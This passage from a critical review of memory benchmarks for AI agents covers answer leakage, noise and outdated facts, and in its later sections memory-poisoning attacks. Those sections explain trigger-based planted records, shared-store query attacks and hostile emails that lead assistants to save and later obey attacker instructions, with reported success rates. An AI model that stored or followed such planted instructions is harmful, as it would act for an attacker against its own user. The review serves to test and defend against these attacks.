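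Facts-first histories are also neater than real ones. Spencer concedes this about the generated users, and several of the six long-history users share the same outline of facts about their work. Real users contradict themselves, drop subjects and leave facts half stated, and no script records the right answer in such cases. Real conversations would capture this behavior, but someone would have to write the answer key by hand.

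### Answers that need no memory

A model may know the answer to a question before it reads any history. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a benchmark covering several kinds of agent work. In its research track, the agent must remember facts from earlier searches and combine them later. The material comes from sources such as Wikipedia and academic search engines, which language models have largely seen in training. With the real names left in, leading models scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 from prior knowledge alone.

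Xu and colleagues therefore made the material fictional. A language model picks out the methods, organisations, people, numbers and years, and invents a substitute for each. A search-and-replace program then makes the same substitutions in the questions, answers, documents and distractors (passages included to mislead or to fill space). The program keeps the names consistent, which matters because a single missed replacement could leave a question and its evidence referring to different things.

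Changing only the answers would have been less work, but it would have changed what the test measures. If a history attributes a famous method to the wrong university, it conflicts with what the model learned in training. A wrong answer could then mean either that the memory system lost the record or that the model relied on its training instead. Invented methods avoid this conflict because the model learned nothing about them in training.

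According to Xu and colleagues, substituting fictional names brought scores without memory down to nearly zero, but their main results support this only for questions that link five or six facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without memory scored 0.009 on those questions, 0.29 on questions that link four facts, and 0.33 on questions that link three. Four-fact questions make up 916 of the 1,194 in the track. The wording of a question or general knowledge of the field may still narrow down the answer. A benchmark that uses fictional names therefore still needs to test the model without memory.

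A model without memory can score above zero even when no answers have leaked. Spencer's answering model got 15.2% of the short-history questions right with no memory, although the users were fictional. Some of those questions test whether the agent declines to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer, and a model with no memory will often decline.

Agents that use tools can also get around memory by looking things up. An agent that forgot why a piece of code failed can often read the code again. For *MemGym*'s questions about software bugs, Xu and colleagues have a model extract facts from each bug report, first with the correct fix in view and then without it. The model then checks the facts against the whole code repository and marks those that the agent could find there. A bug stays in the benchmark only if at least two important facts exist only in memory. The same approach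 would suit an office assistant. If the inbox still contains the email in which Orla's choir announced the move, the assistant may answer correctly by searching the inbox, without using the memory store that the question is meant to test.

These filters can bias a comparison. In the research track, Xu and colleagues keep a question only if the model scores at least as well with curated notes as with the long text they come from. This rule confirms that the notes are sufficient, but it also removes questions on which reading the full text works better. A memory system may therefore outscore a model that reads the full text partly because of this selection.

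### Cues that give away the right action

A memory manager can also do well by relying on patterns in the test's wording. Suppose a test has 50 genuine changes, which the manager should store, and 50 attacks, which it should not. If 40 of the changes contain "now" or "moved" and only 5 of the attacks do, a rule that stores any input with either word handles 40 changes and 45 attacks correctly, or 85 of the 100 inputs, without checking who is speaking or what has changed.

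One can state the condition for a fair test more generally. Let $a$ be the right action for an input and $f$ a surface feature, such as its length. For any rule $g$ that sees only the feature, the test should satisfy

$$\Pr[g(f) = a] \le \max_{a'} \Pr[a = a'] + \varepsilon$$

The first term on the right is the score from always choosing the most common action, here 0.5, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance the tester fixes in advance. The word rule above scores 0.85 and fails by a wide margin. A tester should fit the rule on some inputs and test it on others, since a flexible rule can match a small sample by chance.

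Zhao and colleagues ran checks of this kind when they built their data. Their training data combines the two orders of work. They inserted turns with a known key into a LoCoMo conversation, so the surrounding text is as natural as LoCoMo itself. Among other conditions, the conversation had to include a plan that the speakers never carry out, so that some turns could mention a possible change that should not alter the store.

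Inserted turns can easily stand out. If the changes all came late, a manager could learn to favor late turns, so Zhao and colleagues spread the turns' positions evenly across the right actions. They also required that word overlap, recency, length and cue words not predict the right action beyond fixed thresholds. A language model rewrote any turn that failed, and if the new version also failed, they discarded it and every later input that depended on it.

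Some of the inserted turns come in pairs that differ in one respect. In one kind of pair, the speaker reports a change in their own life in one version, and somebody else reports it in the other. The topic and wording can stay almost the same while the right action changes, so the manager has to identify who is speaking. Removing all the cues from a turn might also remove the information needed to decide. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by giving a solver model only what the manager would see and keeping the turn only if the solver picks the right action.

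Checking one feature at a time can miss a combination that reveals attacks. Long turns and late turns might each be uninformative, while turns that are both long and late are nearly always attacks. A small classifier that uses all the features at once would be a stronger check. The results also need careful interpretation, because some cues are useful in ordinary life. People who have moved tend to say "moved", so a test that removes such words measures how well a manager performs without them, which may be harder than its everyday work.

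Instructions meant to make generated dialogue orderly can introduce new cues. The prompt in *DeltaMem* (2026), which trains memory managers on synthetic conversations, lists the facts each dialogue must contain, with instructions to spread them evenly. It also requires every fact to appear first in a user message. This makes it easy to confirm that the user supplied the fact, but a system that ignored everything the assistant said would lose very little. LongMemEval avoids this by including 56 questions about information the assistant provided.

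Generated conversations can also make it obvious what is being tested. *SubtleMemory* (2026), a benchmark about records that differ in small ways, uses a model to reject sessions that list facts outright or reveal the target too directly. For contradictions, it also rejects sessions in which the speakers point out or settle the conflict, since the agent is supposed to notice it unaided. The final question can give the test away too. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents rely too heavily on what they remember about a user, fixes the memory, the right answer and the tempting wrong answer before a model writes the dialogue. Its last check is that the question does not reveal what the test is about. "Where does my choir rehearse now that it has moved?" would fail that check because it reveals that Tamsin Hall is out of date.

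## Adding noise, outdated facts and misleading memories

Once a tester has a history and a reliable answer key, they can corrupt the memory store and see how the agent's answers change. Much of this corruption can also happen without an attacker. Irrelevant records pile up, two records disagree, facts go out of date, and a true record can mislead the agent on a task it doesn't apply to. A single "noise" score that mixes these problems is hard to interpret because each calls for different behaviour. The examples in the table come from Orla's choir, which moved from Tamsin Hall to Corrow Road School.

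| Corruption | Example | What the tester varies | What stays the same | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant distractor | Her brother's choir rehearses at the library | The number of distractors and how closely they resemble the evidence | The question and the evidence | Give the same answer as without them |
| Conflicting records | Two notes from the same day give the start time as 7:00 and 7:30 | Whether the second note is present | The question, and the source and date of the notes | Follow a rule or further evidence if there is any; otherwise report the conflict |
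| Outdated record | "Rehearses at Tamsin Hall" | Whether the choir has moved, and how plainly Orla says so | The question, the old record and the length of the history | Use the new value for the present and the old one for the past |
| True record that misleads | Orla cycles to rehearsal, and asks how to get there with a keyboard | Whether the record applies to the task | The record | Set the record aside here, but use it where it applies |

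The answer key has to allow for the behaviour in the last column. If nothing favours either start time, a key that accepts only 7:30 rewards a lucky guess. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a change of fact can also undermine records that depend on it, such as restaurant suggestions near a former home. The key should cover those records too. For true records that mislead, the test also needs tasks on which the same records help. Otherwise an agent that ignores its memory will get full marks.

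### Measuring the dose

A test needs several noise levels to show whether an agent copes with a little noise but fails with more. In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) train small models to rewrite stored records for whichever language model will read them next. They tested the rewriting with different amounts of noise, using 34 questions from each of two datasets in which the answer depends on several linked facts. For each question, they put the correct evidence in the store, added zero, one, two or three noisy entries, and shuffled the order. The same language model then answered once from the raw entries and once from the rewritten version.

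Averaged over the four doses of noise, rewriting raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by 4.4 to 21.0 points, depending on the dataset and the reader. The average includes the dose of zero, so a higher average means better answers overall but not necessarily less harm from noise. If $A(n)$ is the score with $n$ noisy entries, the harm is $A(0) - A(n)$. A system that falls from 80 to 60 with three noisy entries still scores higher than one that falls from 58 to 55, but it loses 20 points to the noise rather than 3. The scores at each dose show this difference in harm, but an average over doses hides it.

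The noisy entries in this test cycle through distractors, outdated facts and contradictions, so a second entry may add a new kind of noise as well as more of it. A sudden drop at three entries could therefore come from the number of entries or from the kind of noise. Plotting a separate curve for each kind would help distinguish the two.

Each extra entry also makes the context longer, and length alone can lower scores. GPT-4o lost 26 points on LongMemEval when it read the whole history instead of only the relevant sessions. A tester can measure this effect by running the same questions with neutral filler, meaning records on unrelated subjects with the same length and position as the noisy ones. If $F(n)$ is the score with $n$ filler records, then

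$$A(0) - A(n) = [A(0) - F(n)] + [F(n) - A(n)]$$

The first bracket is the loss from having more to read, and the second is the loss from what the noisy records contain. Suppose an agent scores 80 with clean memory, 72 with three filler records and 60 with three contradictions. Of the 20 points lost, 8 come from the extra text and 12 from the contradictions. Without the filler run, a tester would attribute all 20 to the contradictions. For distractors, the second bracket shows whether their close resemblance to the evidence lowers the score more than the added length alone does.

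Another way to control for length is to swap records instead of adding them. *The Compliance Trap* (2026), a study of web agents, gives each task in its own benchmark three alternative memories: one with helpful advice, one with conflicting advice and one from a different task. All three have the same format and are 500 to 1,200 characters long. Agents followed the conflicting advice 25 to 41 percentage points more often than the helpful advice. The helpful advice often matched what the model would have done anyway, which left less for it to change, so the gap does not necessarily mean that agents prefer bad advice.

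Many memory systems pass a fixed number of records to the answering model, so an extra record in the store may not lengthen the context, but it can displace a record the agent needs. Karunanidhi's false statements made up only 1.2% of the store, but one can't tell from that figure how many of them the answering model saw. A dose curve is easier to interpret if the tester reports both how many corrupted records are in the store and how many reach the answering model.

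### Noise from users and tools

Corruption can also enter earlier, through what the agent receives from users and tools. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this noise in agents without persistent memory, but a memory system could save any of it for later sessions. The paper derives five types of user noise and five of tool noise from logs of real interactions. The user types are ambiguous instructions, contradictory instructions, irrelevant information, drifting topics and requests that test the limits of the agent's knowledge. The tool types are failed calls, incomplete responses, factual errors, misleading content and irrelevant material.

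A language model adds the noise to existing benchmarks. Wang, Chen and colleagues repeatedly revised the model's instructions to make a strong reference agent fail as often as possible while keeping each task solvable. They then used the final instructions, unchanged, for every agent. Keeping tasks solvable matters just as much in a memory test. If the noise deletes the only record of Orla's new venue, a wrong answer doesn't show how well the agent handles noise.

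Noise lowered scores by an average of 20.8% across 24 models. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of conversations in which agents use tools, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 without noise, 0.72 with user noise and 0.61 with tool noise. Agents can often guess what a user meant by a muddled message, but they can't guess what a failed tool would have returned.

The types of noise are realistic, but their strength was chosen by searching for whatever does the most damage. The 20.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what agents lose in ordinary use. The main results also compare clean runs with only one level of noise, so they don't show how the harm grows as noise increases.

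For most models, noise also did more harm in the middle of a task than near the beginning or end. A memory test that corrupts only the first or last session could miss a similar effect.

### When facts change

In MemoryAgentBench's fact-consolidation task, when two statements conflict, the later one is always right. Spencer notes that published scores on the task's single-step questions include 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Zep. Qin and Lu's plain numbered store scored 90% to 94%. The set-ups differ, but a gap this large suggests that the problem lies in how the memory systems extract and retrieve records, since a small model can pick the later statement when it sees both in order.

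Strong models can easily track explicit changes to facts when they see the whole history. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) first tested models on generated conversations with updates such as "I moved again; I'm in Atlanta now", and the leading models answered every question correctly. It therefore switched to the 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, where the updates are less direct. The model either saw all the relevant sessions at once or read them one at a time, keeping notes of at most 300 characters. It rewrote the notes after each session and answered from them alone. GPT-5.4 scored 92% with the sessions in view and 77% with the notes.

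Patel then lengthened the history from about two sessions to about 48 and tested GPT-4.1-mini on 25 of the questions. Accuracy with 300-character notes fell from 68% to 28%. Lengthening the notes in proportion to the history, to about 7,150 characters, left accuracy at 28%. The longer notes corrected four answers but made four others wrong. With so few questions, a true gain or loss of 20 points would be hard to rule out, so this is weak evidence that longer notes don't help.

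It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from failures to update. As Patel acknowledges, the added sessions are distractors and contain no further changes to the fact in question. When Patel asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about Rachel. That note-taker had lost the fact altogether, whereas an agent with an outdated record would have given the old address. Asking about facts that never changed, using the same histories, would show how much of the fall is ordinary forgetting. Counting wrong answers that give the old value separately from those that give no value would also help.

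People often reveal that something in their lives has changed without saying so directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such cases, with histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the old and new statements concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The filler sessions come from LongMemEval, and Chao and colleagues removed any that might themselves update the fact.

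Each case has three questions. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). The second is worded as if the old fact were still true ("since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The third is an ordinary request whose correct answer depends on the current facts ("can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"). The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for cases where the fact itself changes and then for cases where a change to one fact undermines another.

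| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, whole history | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 |
| LightMem, a memory system | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 |
| CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best existing model in the study, scoring 55.2% overall. It usually recognised that a fact was outdated when asked about it directly, but accepted the same fact when a question assumed it was true. It would have scored much higher on a test with only direct questions.

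On questions with a false assumption, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in its top 20 records 77.5% of the time, but still answered wrongly in 99% of those cases. When new information arrives, CUPMem marks each old record as active, outdated, replaced or unresolved, which helps greatly against false assumptions. CUPMem still did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, but it runs on GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model.

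The comparison between memory systems and a plain model is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini on its own scored 8.7%, and only one of the five existing memory systems built on it, LightMem, scored higher. But the full histories did not fit in the plain model's context window, so Chao and colleagues cut some of the filler and always kept the two sessions that mattered, which made its search easier.

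Some of the inferences in *STALE* are also open to doubt. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The agent is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Chen and Le object that many STALE pairs only suggest a change, which applies here, and an agent that asks the user whether they have moved deserves credit.

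How a store presents old values also affects accuracy. In Spencer's tests, agents answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when each record gave a fact's history in prose, and 72 when the store returned old and new values as separate dated relations. Spencer attributes the difference to old values reappearing in the answering model's input.

### Contamination that builds up

In the tests so far, the tester corrupts the store once. In real use, an agent's own answers go back into the store, and users praise some of them. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulates this over three rounds. The agent starts with a mix of sound and misleading records. Most of the misleading ones are largely accurate but omit a warning or generalise too far, such as a note that a medicine relieves headaches that doesn't mention who should avoid it. After each round, the software adds the agent's answer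 to the store, and the next round poses a related question. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers.

The benchmark has 108 cases with questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 in which the agent carries out a workflow with tools. Xie and colleagues report an attack success rate, defined as the share of responses that a judge model labels unsafe or misleading. A response can count for giving dangerous advice or for failing to warn about the risk.

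Averaged over nine models and both sets of cases, the reported rates are 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1% in the three rounds without feedback, and 71.6%, 84.9% and 87.8% with biased feedback. Two of these figures do not match the paper's results for individual models, which average about 79.6% in round two without feedback and 75.4% in round one with it. Feedback comes after the first answer, so the round-one rates should be about equal, and with the corrected figure they are. The increase from round one to round three with feedback is then about 12 points instead of 16.

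Even the corrected increase is not all due to memory, because the questions change from round to round. Xie and colleagues also ran some models with no memory, and the results for Qwen3-32B without feedback show why that control is needed:

| Share of unsafe responses (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no memory | 50.5 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| Questions, with memory | 85.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 |
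| Workflows, no memory | 78.3 | 83.1 | 89.2 |
| Workflows, with memory | 77.1 | 86.9 | 89.2 |

On questions, the contaminated store did a lot of harm, but the gap between the two conditions was widest in round one, before any of the agent's answers had entered the store. The same was true of the two other models tested this way. On workflows, the rate rose about as much without memory as with it, so the later tasks were probably harder. Qwen3-Next-80B, the other model tested on workflows without memory, also did no better without it.

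Comparing results within the same round avoids the problem of questions changing between rounds. In round three, biased feedback raised the average rate from about 80% to 88%. Feedback also adds text to the store, so a run with neutral comments of the same length would show how much of the eight-point increase comes from the praise and complaints.

Xie and colleagues also added safety guidelines to the system prompt that told the model to examine retrieved content critically and reject unsafe advice. On questions, this lowered the average rate in round one from 76.2% to 55.5%. The rate was still 54.5% in round three, but 69.6% with biased feedback. On workflows, the guidelines made almost no difference by round three (83% compared with 84%). Part of the improvement on questions may have little to do with memory, since a model that adds more warnings will look safer to this judge whatever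 its memory contains. Testing the same guidelines on the model without memory would help check this.

A tool for correcting misleading records worked better, with an average rate of 38% on questions in round one. But agents answering questions also had a web search tool, which could have improved their answers even if they corrected no records. On workflows, where agents had only the correction tool, the rate in round three was 76%.

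### True records that mislead

A record can describe the user accurately and still be the wrong basis for an answer. *MemSyco-Bench* has five tasks that differ in how much a memory should count:

- On questions of fact, the user's beliefs and tastes are no evidence. Liking a city doesn't make it a capital.
- A preference may not apply to the present task. A taste for concise writing is no reason to leave required details out of a team report.
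- Verified evidence should outweigh a preference, for example when a favourite laptop has worse specifications than another model.
- When a preference has changed, the agent should follow the new one.
- When the user wants personal advice, the agent should use what it remembers.

Qwen3-8B answered 49% of factual questions correctly with no memory and 26% to 36% with seven memory systems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 74% to between 56% and 63%. The benchmark also measures how often the agent wrongly followed its memory, which helps explain the errors. On the task about preferences that don't apply, Qwen3-8B was right 70% of the time with the full dialogue and 13% with Mem0, but the share of answers that wrongly followed the preference rose only from 25% to 27%. Most of the lost accuracy must have another cause, perhaps task details that Mem0 failed to supply.

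Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points where evidence conflicted with a preference and the model could see the full dialogue. The same instruction lowered accuracy on personal advice by 13 to 21 points across the set-ups, so it would have looked like a clear improvement if the benchmark had left out the advice task.

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 1,050 cases where old habits of reasoning carry over to a new problem. (The benchmark of the same name in *The Compliance Trap* is a different one.) The cases fall into four groups. In 350, a method that worked before fails on a new problem. In another 350, the rules of an earlier task no longer apply, as when the user asked for a strict XML format in production and now wants a single plain number. In 150, harsh criticism of a correct action in one case makes the model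 less likely to take the same action in another. The last 200 use plainly false safety claims from a fictional or test setting, so they don't involve true records.

Each model ran with no memory, with the full history, and with each of four memory systems. The score is the average of a judge model's marks for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85% with no memory and between 55% and 71% with the full history or a memory system. Qwen3-30B scored 82% with no memory and between 63% and 71% with memory.

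Every final question can be answered without the history, so memory can rarely improve an answer but can often make it worse. The results therefore do not show that models are better off without memory in general. For this reason, Wang, Luo and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test of harmful influence.

To check whether the mere presence of a history lowered scores, they also ran one control that kept the task and the relevant history but removed the trap. On a subset of the cases with changed rules, the score was 92% with no memory, 94% with the harmless history and 31% with the trap. In the cases with harsh criticism, the scores were 87%, 84% and 69%. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the trap.

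On the same subset, the score dropped from 92% to 36% with a quarter of the history and to 31% with all of it. Shortening the memory would do little good here, because even a quarter of the history is enough to form the habit.

The expected answer is sometimes debatable. One set of cases uses a number game in which the player must reach 24. The earlier rounds use only the four basic arithmetic operations, as in the standard game, but the final round needs a factorial. Wang, Luo and colleagues allow factorials, though a model that has seen only the earlier rounds could reasonably infer that the user is playing by the standard rules.

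They propose a prompt that warns the model about misleading memories. It raised scores by 11 to 15 points with Gemini and by 3 to 4 with Qwen, and did not lower scores on LongMemEval. But the prompt describes the same four kinds of trap that the benchmark contains, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds. LongMemEval mainly tests recall of facts, so it might not reveal the loss in personal advice that *MemSyco-Bench* found. PersistBench, a related benchmark that *Memadapter* (2026) describes, includes 100 cases in which memory should help and 400 in which it may mislead.

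## Planting hostile content: attackers and entry points

A test with a planted record needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see, control and know. The false invoicing preference could get into a store in at least three ways. Somebody with access to the database could insert it, another user of the same assistant could get the assistant to save it, or a stranger could put it in an email. The record may be identical in all three cases, but a user whose assistant has a private, well-protected store mainly has to worry about the email.

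*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) sorts attacks by who writes the record and how the hostile content reaches the writer. *MEMSAD* (2026) ranks attackers by access. The strongest can put any text in the store, a weaker one can add only what the agent saves from ordinary queries, and the weakest can add only one record, with content fixed in advance. When the agent writes the record, the memory system can reject or reword the content, but an attacker who writes directly to the database skips that step.

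### Direct access to the store

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can add a few records to the memory store. Each record pairs a request with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent, and the request contains a short piece of text called a trigger. The attacker knows the embedding model and uses it to choose a trigger that will cause the planted records to be retrieved. The attack works only if a later request also contains the trigger. On requests without it, the agents lost less than 1% of their normal performance.

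The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80% across three agents, with planted records making up less than 0.1% of the store. The introduction gives success rates of 82% for retrieval and 63% for the whole attack. The abstract's figure therefore seems closer to a retrieval rate, and 63% is the better guide to how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

A high score in such a test shows that the agent will find and follow harmful records once they are in the store and the trigger is in the request, but not that an outsider could arrange either condition. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls direct access to a personal assistant's memory impractical because the attacker would need the user's credentials. Chen and colleagues have in mind stores hosted by a third party and knowledge bases anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, where it is more reasonable to assume direct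 access.

Writing hostile text directly into the memory store is still useful for studying how an agent retrieves and uses memories separately from how it writes them. *MemForm* (2026) does this in one of its interventions and acknowledges that it assumes stronger access. But the method also assumes that the text always gets stored. In *MemoryDojo*, Mem0 often left the planted text out of its store, so a direct-write test of Mem0 would overstate the danger from an email.

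### Ordinary queries to a shared agent

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by a regular user who can send queries and read the answers but can't directly edit the memory database or change anyone else's queries. The agents save past queries together with the reasoning that answered them, then use these records as worked examples for similar queries. The attacker's queries lead the agent to write and save faulty reasoning. In the medical version, the attacker wants the agent to look up a different patient from the one another user asks about.

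The agents produced the intended faulty reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries, and later produced the harmful reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' queries. The 76.8% is an average over six combinations of agent, model and dataset, whose rates ranged from 57% on one set of patient records to 99% for a shopping agent.

MINJA depends on all users sharing one memory store. A high score shows that one customer or colleague can mislead another, which is a real concern for an agent serving a whole hospital or office. It is weak evidence about an assistant that keeps a separate store for each user. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack an account, but an attacker who can speak as the user is much more powerful than the one they tested.

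Two of the three agents also saved every record, while the shopping agent saved only successful purchases. A memory system that extracts short facts might discard the faulty reasoning, so the 98.2% can't be assumed to apply to systems such as Mem0.

The memory stores were also small. They began empty or with four records, and for most datasets the attacker's 15 queries arrived in random order among 50 ordinary ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, attack success on the patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They suggest that queries about different patients look so alike that ordinary records crowd out the planted ones. Attack success on the shopping agent barely fell, from 98.9% to 97.8%. A hospital's store could hold many thousands of records, and we can't tell from these results how well the attack would work there.

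### Web pages, emails and tool results

Most benchmarks from 2026 assume the attacker is an outsider who controls only something the agent reads. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker changes a tool result but not the user's requests, the system prompt, the memory system or later tool results. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) mixes a hostile email with harmless ones on various topics, then tests the agent in a new session where it can no longer see the hostile email.

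Whether an agent stores a false memory can depend heavily on the model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) used 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, code or a legal filing, with a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions.

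Too few writes succeeded with Sonnet for Pulipaka and colleagues to measure the later steps reliably, so they tested retrieval and use separately, on a fixed sample of 400 false memories. This makes the models easier to compare, but for a model that rarely stores the payload, the later results apply to a situation the attack seldom produces.

A high attack success rate for this kind of attacker shows that someone with no account and no access to the memory store can change what the agent does in later sessions. Of the three threat models, this one is closest to the situation of an ordinary user with a private assistant. But these tests ensure that the agent receives the hostile text, and they usually follow it with a request on a related subject. In everyday use, a spam filter may catch the email, or the user may never open the page. The prompts Microsoft found on real websites show that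 companies are trying to plant memories, but not how often they succeed.

Some tests also use conditions that a deployed system wouldn't allow. *When Agents Remember Too Much* criticises one earlier tool-based attack because the agent had to store the same payload hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop this attack.

### Four write channels

An email can become a record in several ways, and Dash and colleagues built their benchmark, MPBench, around the differences. Their attacker can't read or edit the store, pose as the user or see the agent's reasoning, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on. They exclude stores shared between users, so MINJA falls outside their threat model. They distinguish four write channels by what starts the write and what decides its content:

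- **Explicit instruction.** The email tells the assistant to remember the invoicing rule, and the assistant saves it as given. The instruction both starts the write and determines what the record contains.
- **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the assistant to save anything useful. The email merely mentions the rule, and the model judges that it is worth keeping.
- **Compaction of history.** When the context window fills up or the session ends, the software condenses the history into memory. The rule gets into the store if the summary includes it.
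- **Experience into procedure.** After finishing a billing task, the agent saves the steps for reuse. If the email led it to send the extra copy, that step becomes part of the procedure.

If a user directly asks the agent to turn its work into a procedure, the write belongs to the first channel, because an instruction started it. In the fourth channel, the agent decides that the work is worth saving. Dash and colleagues warn that an agent that refines its procedures may then treat each error-free run as confirmation that the hostile step belongs in the procedure.

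MPBench also divides payloads by how easy they are to spot. A strong-signal payload has wording that a classifier could detect in the raw text, such as an instruction to save something. A weak-signal payload reads like an ordinary fact or a record of past work.

The line between strong and weak signals is less clear in the benchmark itself. A phrase that Dash and colleagues list as a mark of explicit instructions also appears in their example of a weak-signal fact. They classify the compaction attacks as strong-signal, but their instructions for generating these attacks include weaker versions that blend into the surrounding text. Comparing strong and weak signals therefore partly means comparing types of attack.

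### How two agents fared on MPBench

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases, which a language model wrote from templates. They cover tasks such as email, web browsing and running scripts. Another 2,997 cases contain no attack. In some of these, the agent should store nothing. In others, it has something legitimate to store, and these can be used to check whether a detector raises false alarms on useful content.

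Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, a judge model checked whether any stored record contained the attacker's instruction, even if reworded. The agent then received a related request in a new session. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of attacks that stored the instruction. Despite its name, the "retrieval success rate" counts responses that followed the instruction, and only in cases where the write succeeded. The table gives both rates as percentages.

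| Type of attack | Signal | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: followed later | HERMES: written | HERMES: followed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to save | Strong | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Instruction that waits for a common user reply | Strong | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Repeated claim that survives compaction | Strong | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| False fact | Weak | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
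| False record of past work | Weak | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Hostile step in a saved procedure | Weak | n/a | n/a | 58.33 | 61.67 |
| Average | | 34.25 | 17.40 | 66.67 | 64.70 |

OpenClaw has no channel for turning experience into procedures, so its averages cover five types of attack, while those for HERMES cover six. On the five shared types, average write success for HERMES is 68.3%, which slightly widens the gap between the two agents.

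On OpenClaw, strong-signal attacks wrote to memory 44% of the time on average, compared with 20% for weak-signal attacks. On HERMES, the averages were 68% and 65%. But the most obvious attack, a direct instruction to save, had the lowest write success on HERMES, and on OpenClaw it did worse than a false record of past work. Easily detectable wording may prompt the model to write but also make it more likely to reject the attack.

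Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to their memory design. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory after 2,200 characters, a limit that a hostile document can easily reach. It also loads its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the planted record is already in context when the next request arrives. Old records enter OpenClaw's context only if the agent searches for them.

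This explanation fits the averages, and automatic loading would account for much of the gap in the later sessions. But the two agents also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the saving policy or of automatic loading. A better test would change one thing at a time in HERMES, giving it the stricter saving policy in one run and turning off automatic loading in another. Automatic loading also can't explain why HERMES followed 93% of the stored delayed instructions but only 35% of the false records of past work, since HERMES loads both automatically.

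All of MPBench's results come from a single model, which is a serious limitation given the variation that Pulipaka and colleagues found between models. The way it delivers payloads is also a serious limitation. For email, Slack and web browsing, the test software puts the hostile text next to the user's request, labels it as external and tells the agent to treat it as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it through a tool call.

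The label could make the agent more careful than it would be in real use. But the agent can't miss text that comes with the request, whereas it might never open the same email in an inbox. Dash and colleagues state that the form of delivery does not affect behaviour, but they also list it as a limitation, and their main results combine both forms. Running the same payloads both ways would show whether the form of delivery matters.

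### Harm that depends on other records or a later request

Each of those payloads is meant to plant one instruction. *MemPoison*, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, varies how the harm arises. Of its 1,227 cases, 353 plant a single harmful record. Another 253 spread the harm over several records that look innocent separately, such as one that mentions a new server and another that gives its address. The remaining 621 plant a record that matters only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report.

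With no defence, ten models gave the response the attacker wanted in 45% of the single-record cases, 52% of the combined cases and 77% of the cases activated by a trigger. The overall rate was 63%, partly because half the cases belong to the group with the highest rate. Weighting the three groups equally gives 58%.

One possible reason for the high rate for delayed attacks is that a rule for a special situation may not contradict anything already in the store, whereas a single harmful record usually does, which gives the model evidence against it. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

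The result for combined records depends heavily on retrieval. The agent receives only three records for each request, so an attack split across three records must fill all three places. Gao and colleagues point out that many of these attacks fail because the search returns only some of the pieces. Showing the agent more records could make such attacks more effective, even if the store stayed the same.

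The tests also cover three types of memory store: one that keeps whole passages, one that splits them into facts, and one that keeps both passages and summaries. The whole-passage store was the most vulnerable, and the fact store was the least. Splitting a passage can separate a harmful claim from the words that would have brought it up in a search.

The planted messages come from a user, a tool or another agent, but without a defence the test software stores all of them. The rates therefore measure what happens after a successful write, as in *AgentPoison*. Messages attributed to tools and other agents did more harm than those attributed to users, but this can't be because the agents were more likely to save them.

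Human reviewers rejected 1,007 of the 2,575 candidate cases, often because a single-record attack was too obvious or unrealistic. This makes the benchmark better at testing agents against careful attackers, but less useful for estimating how often a crude attack would work.

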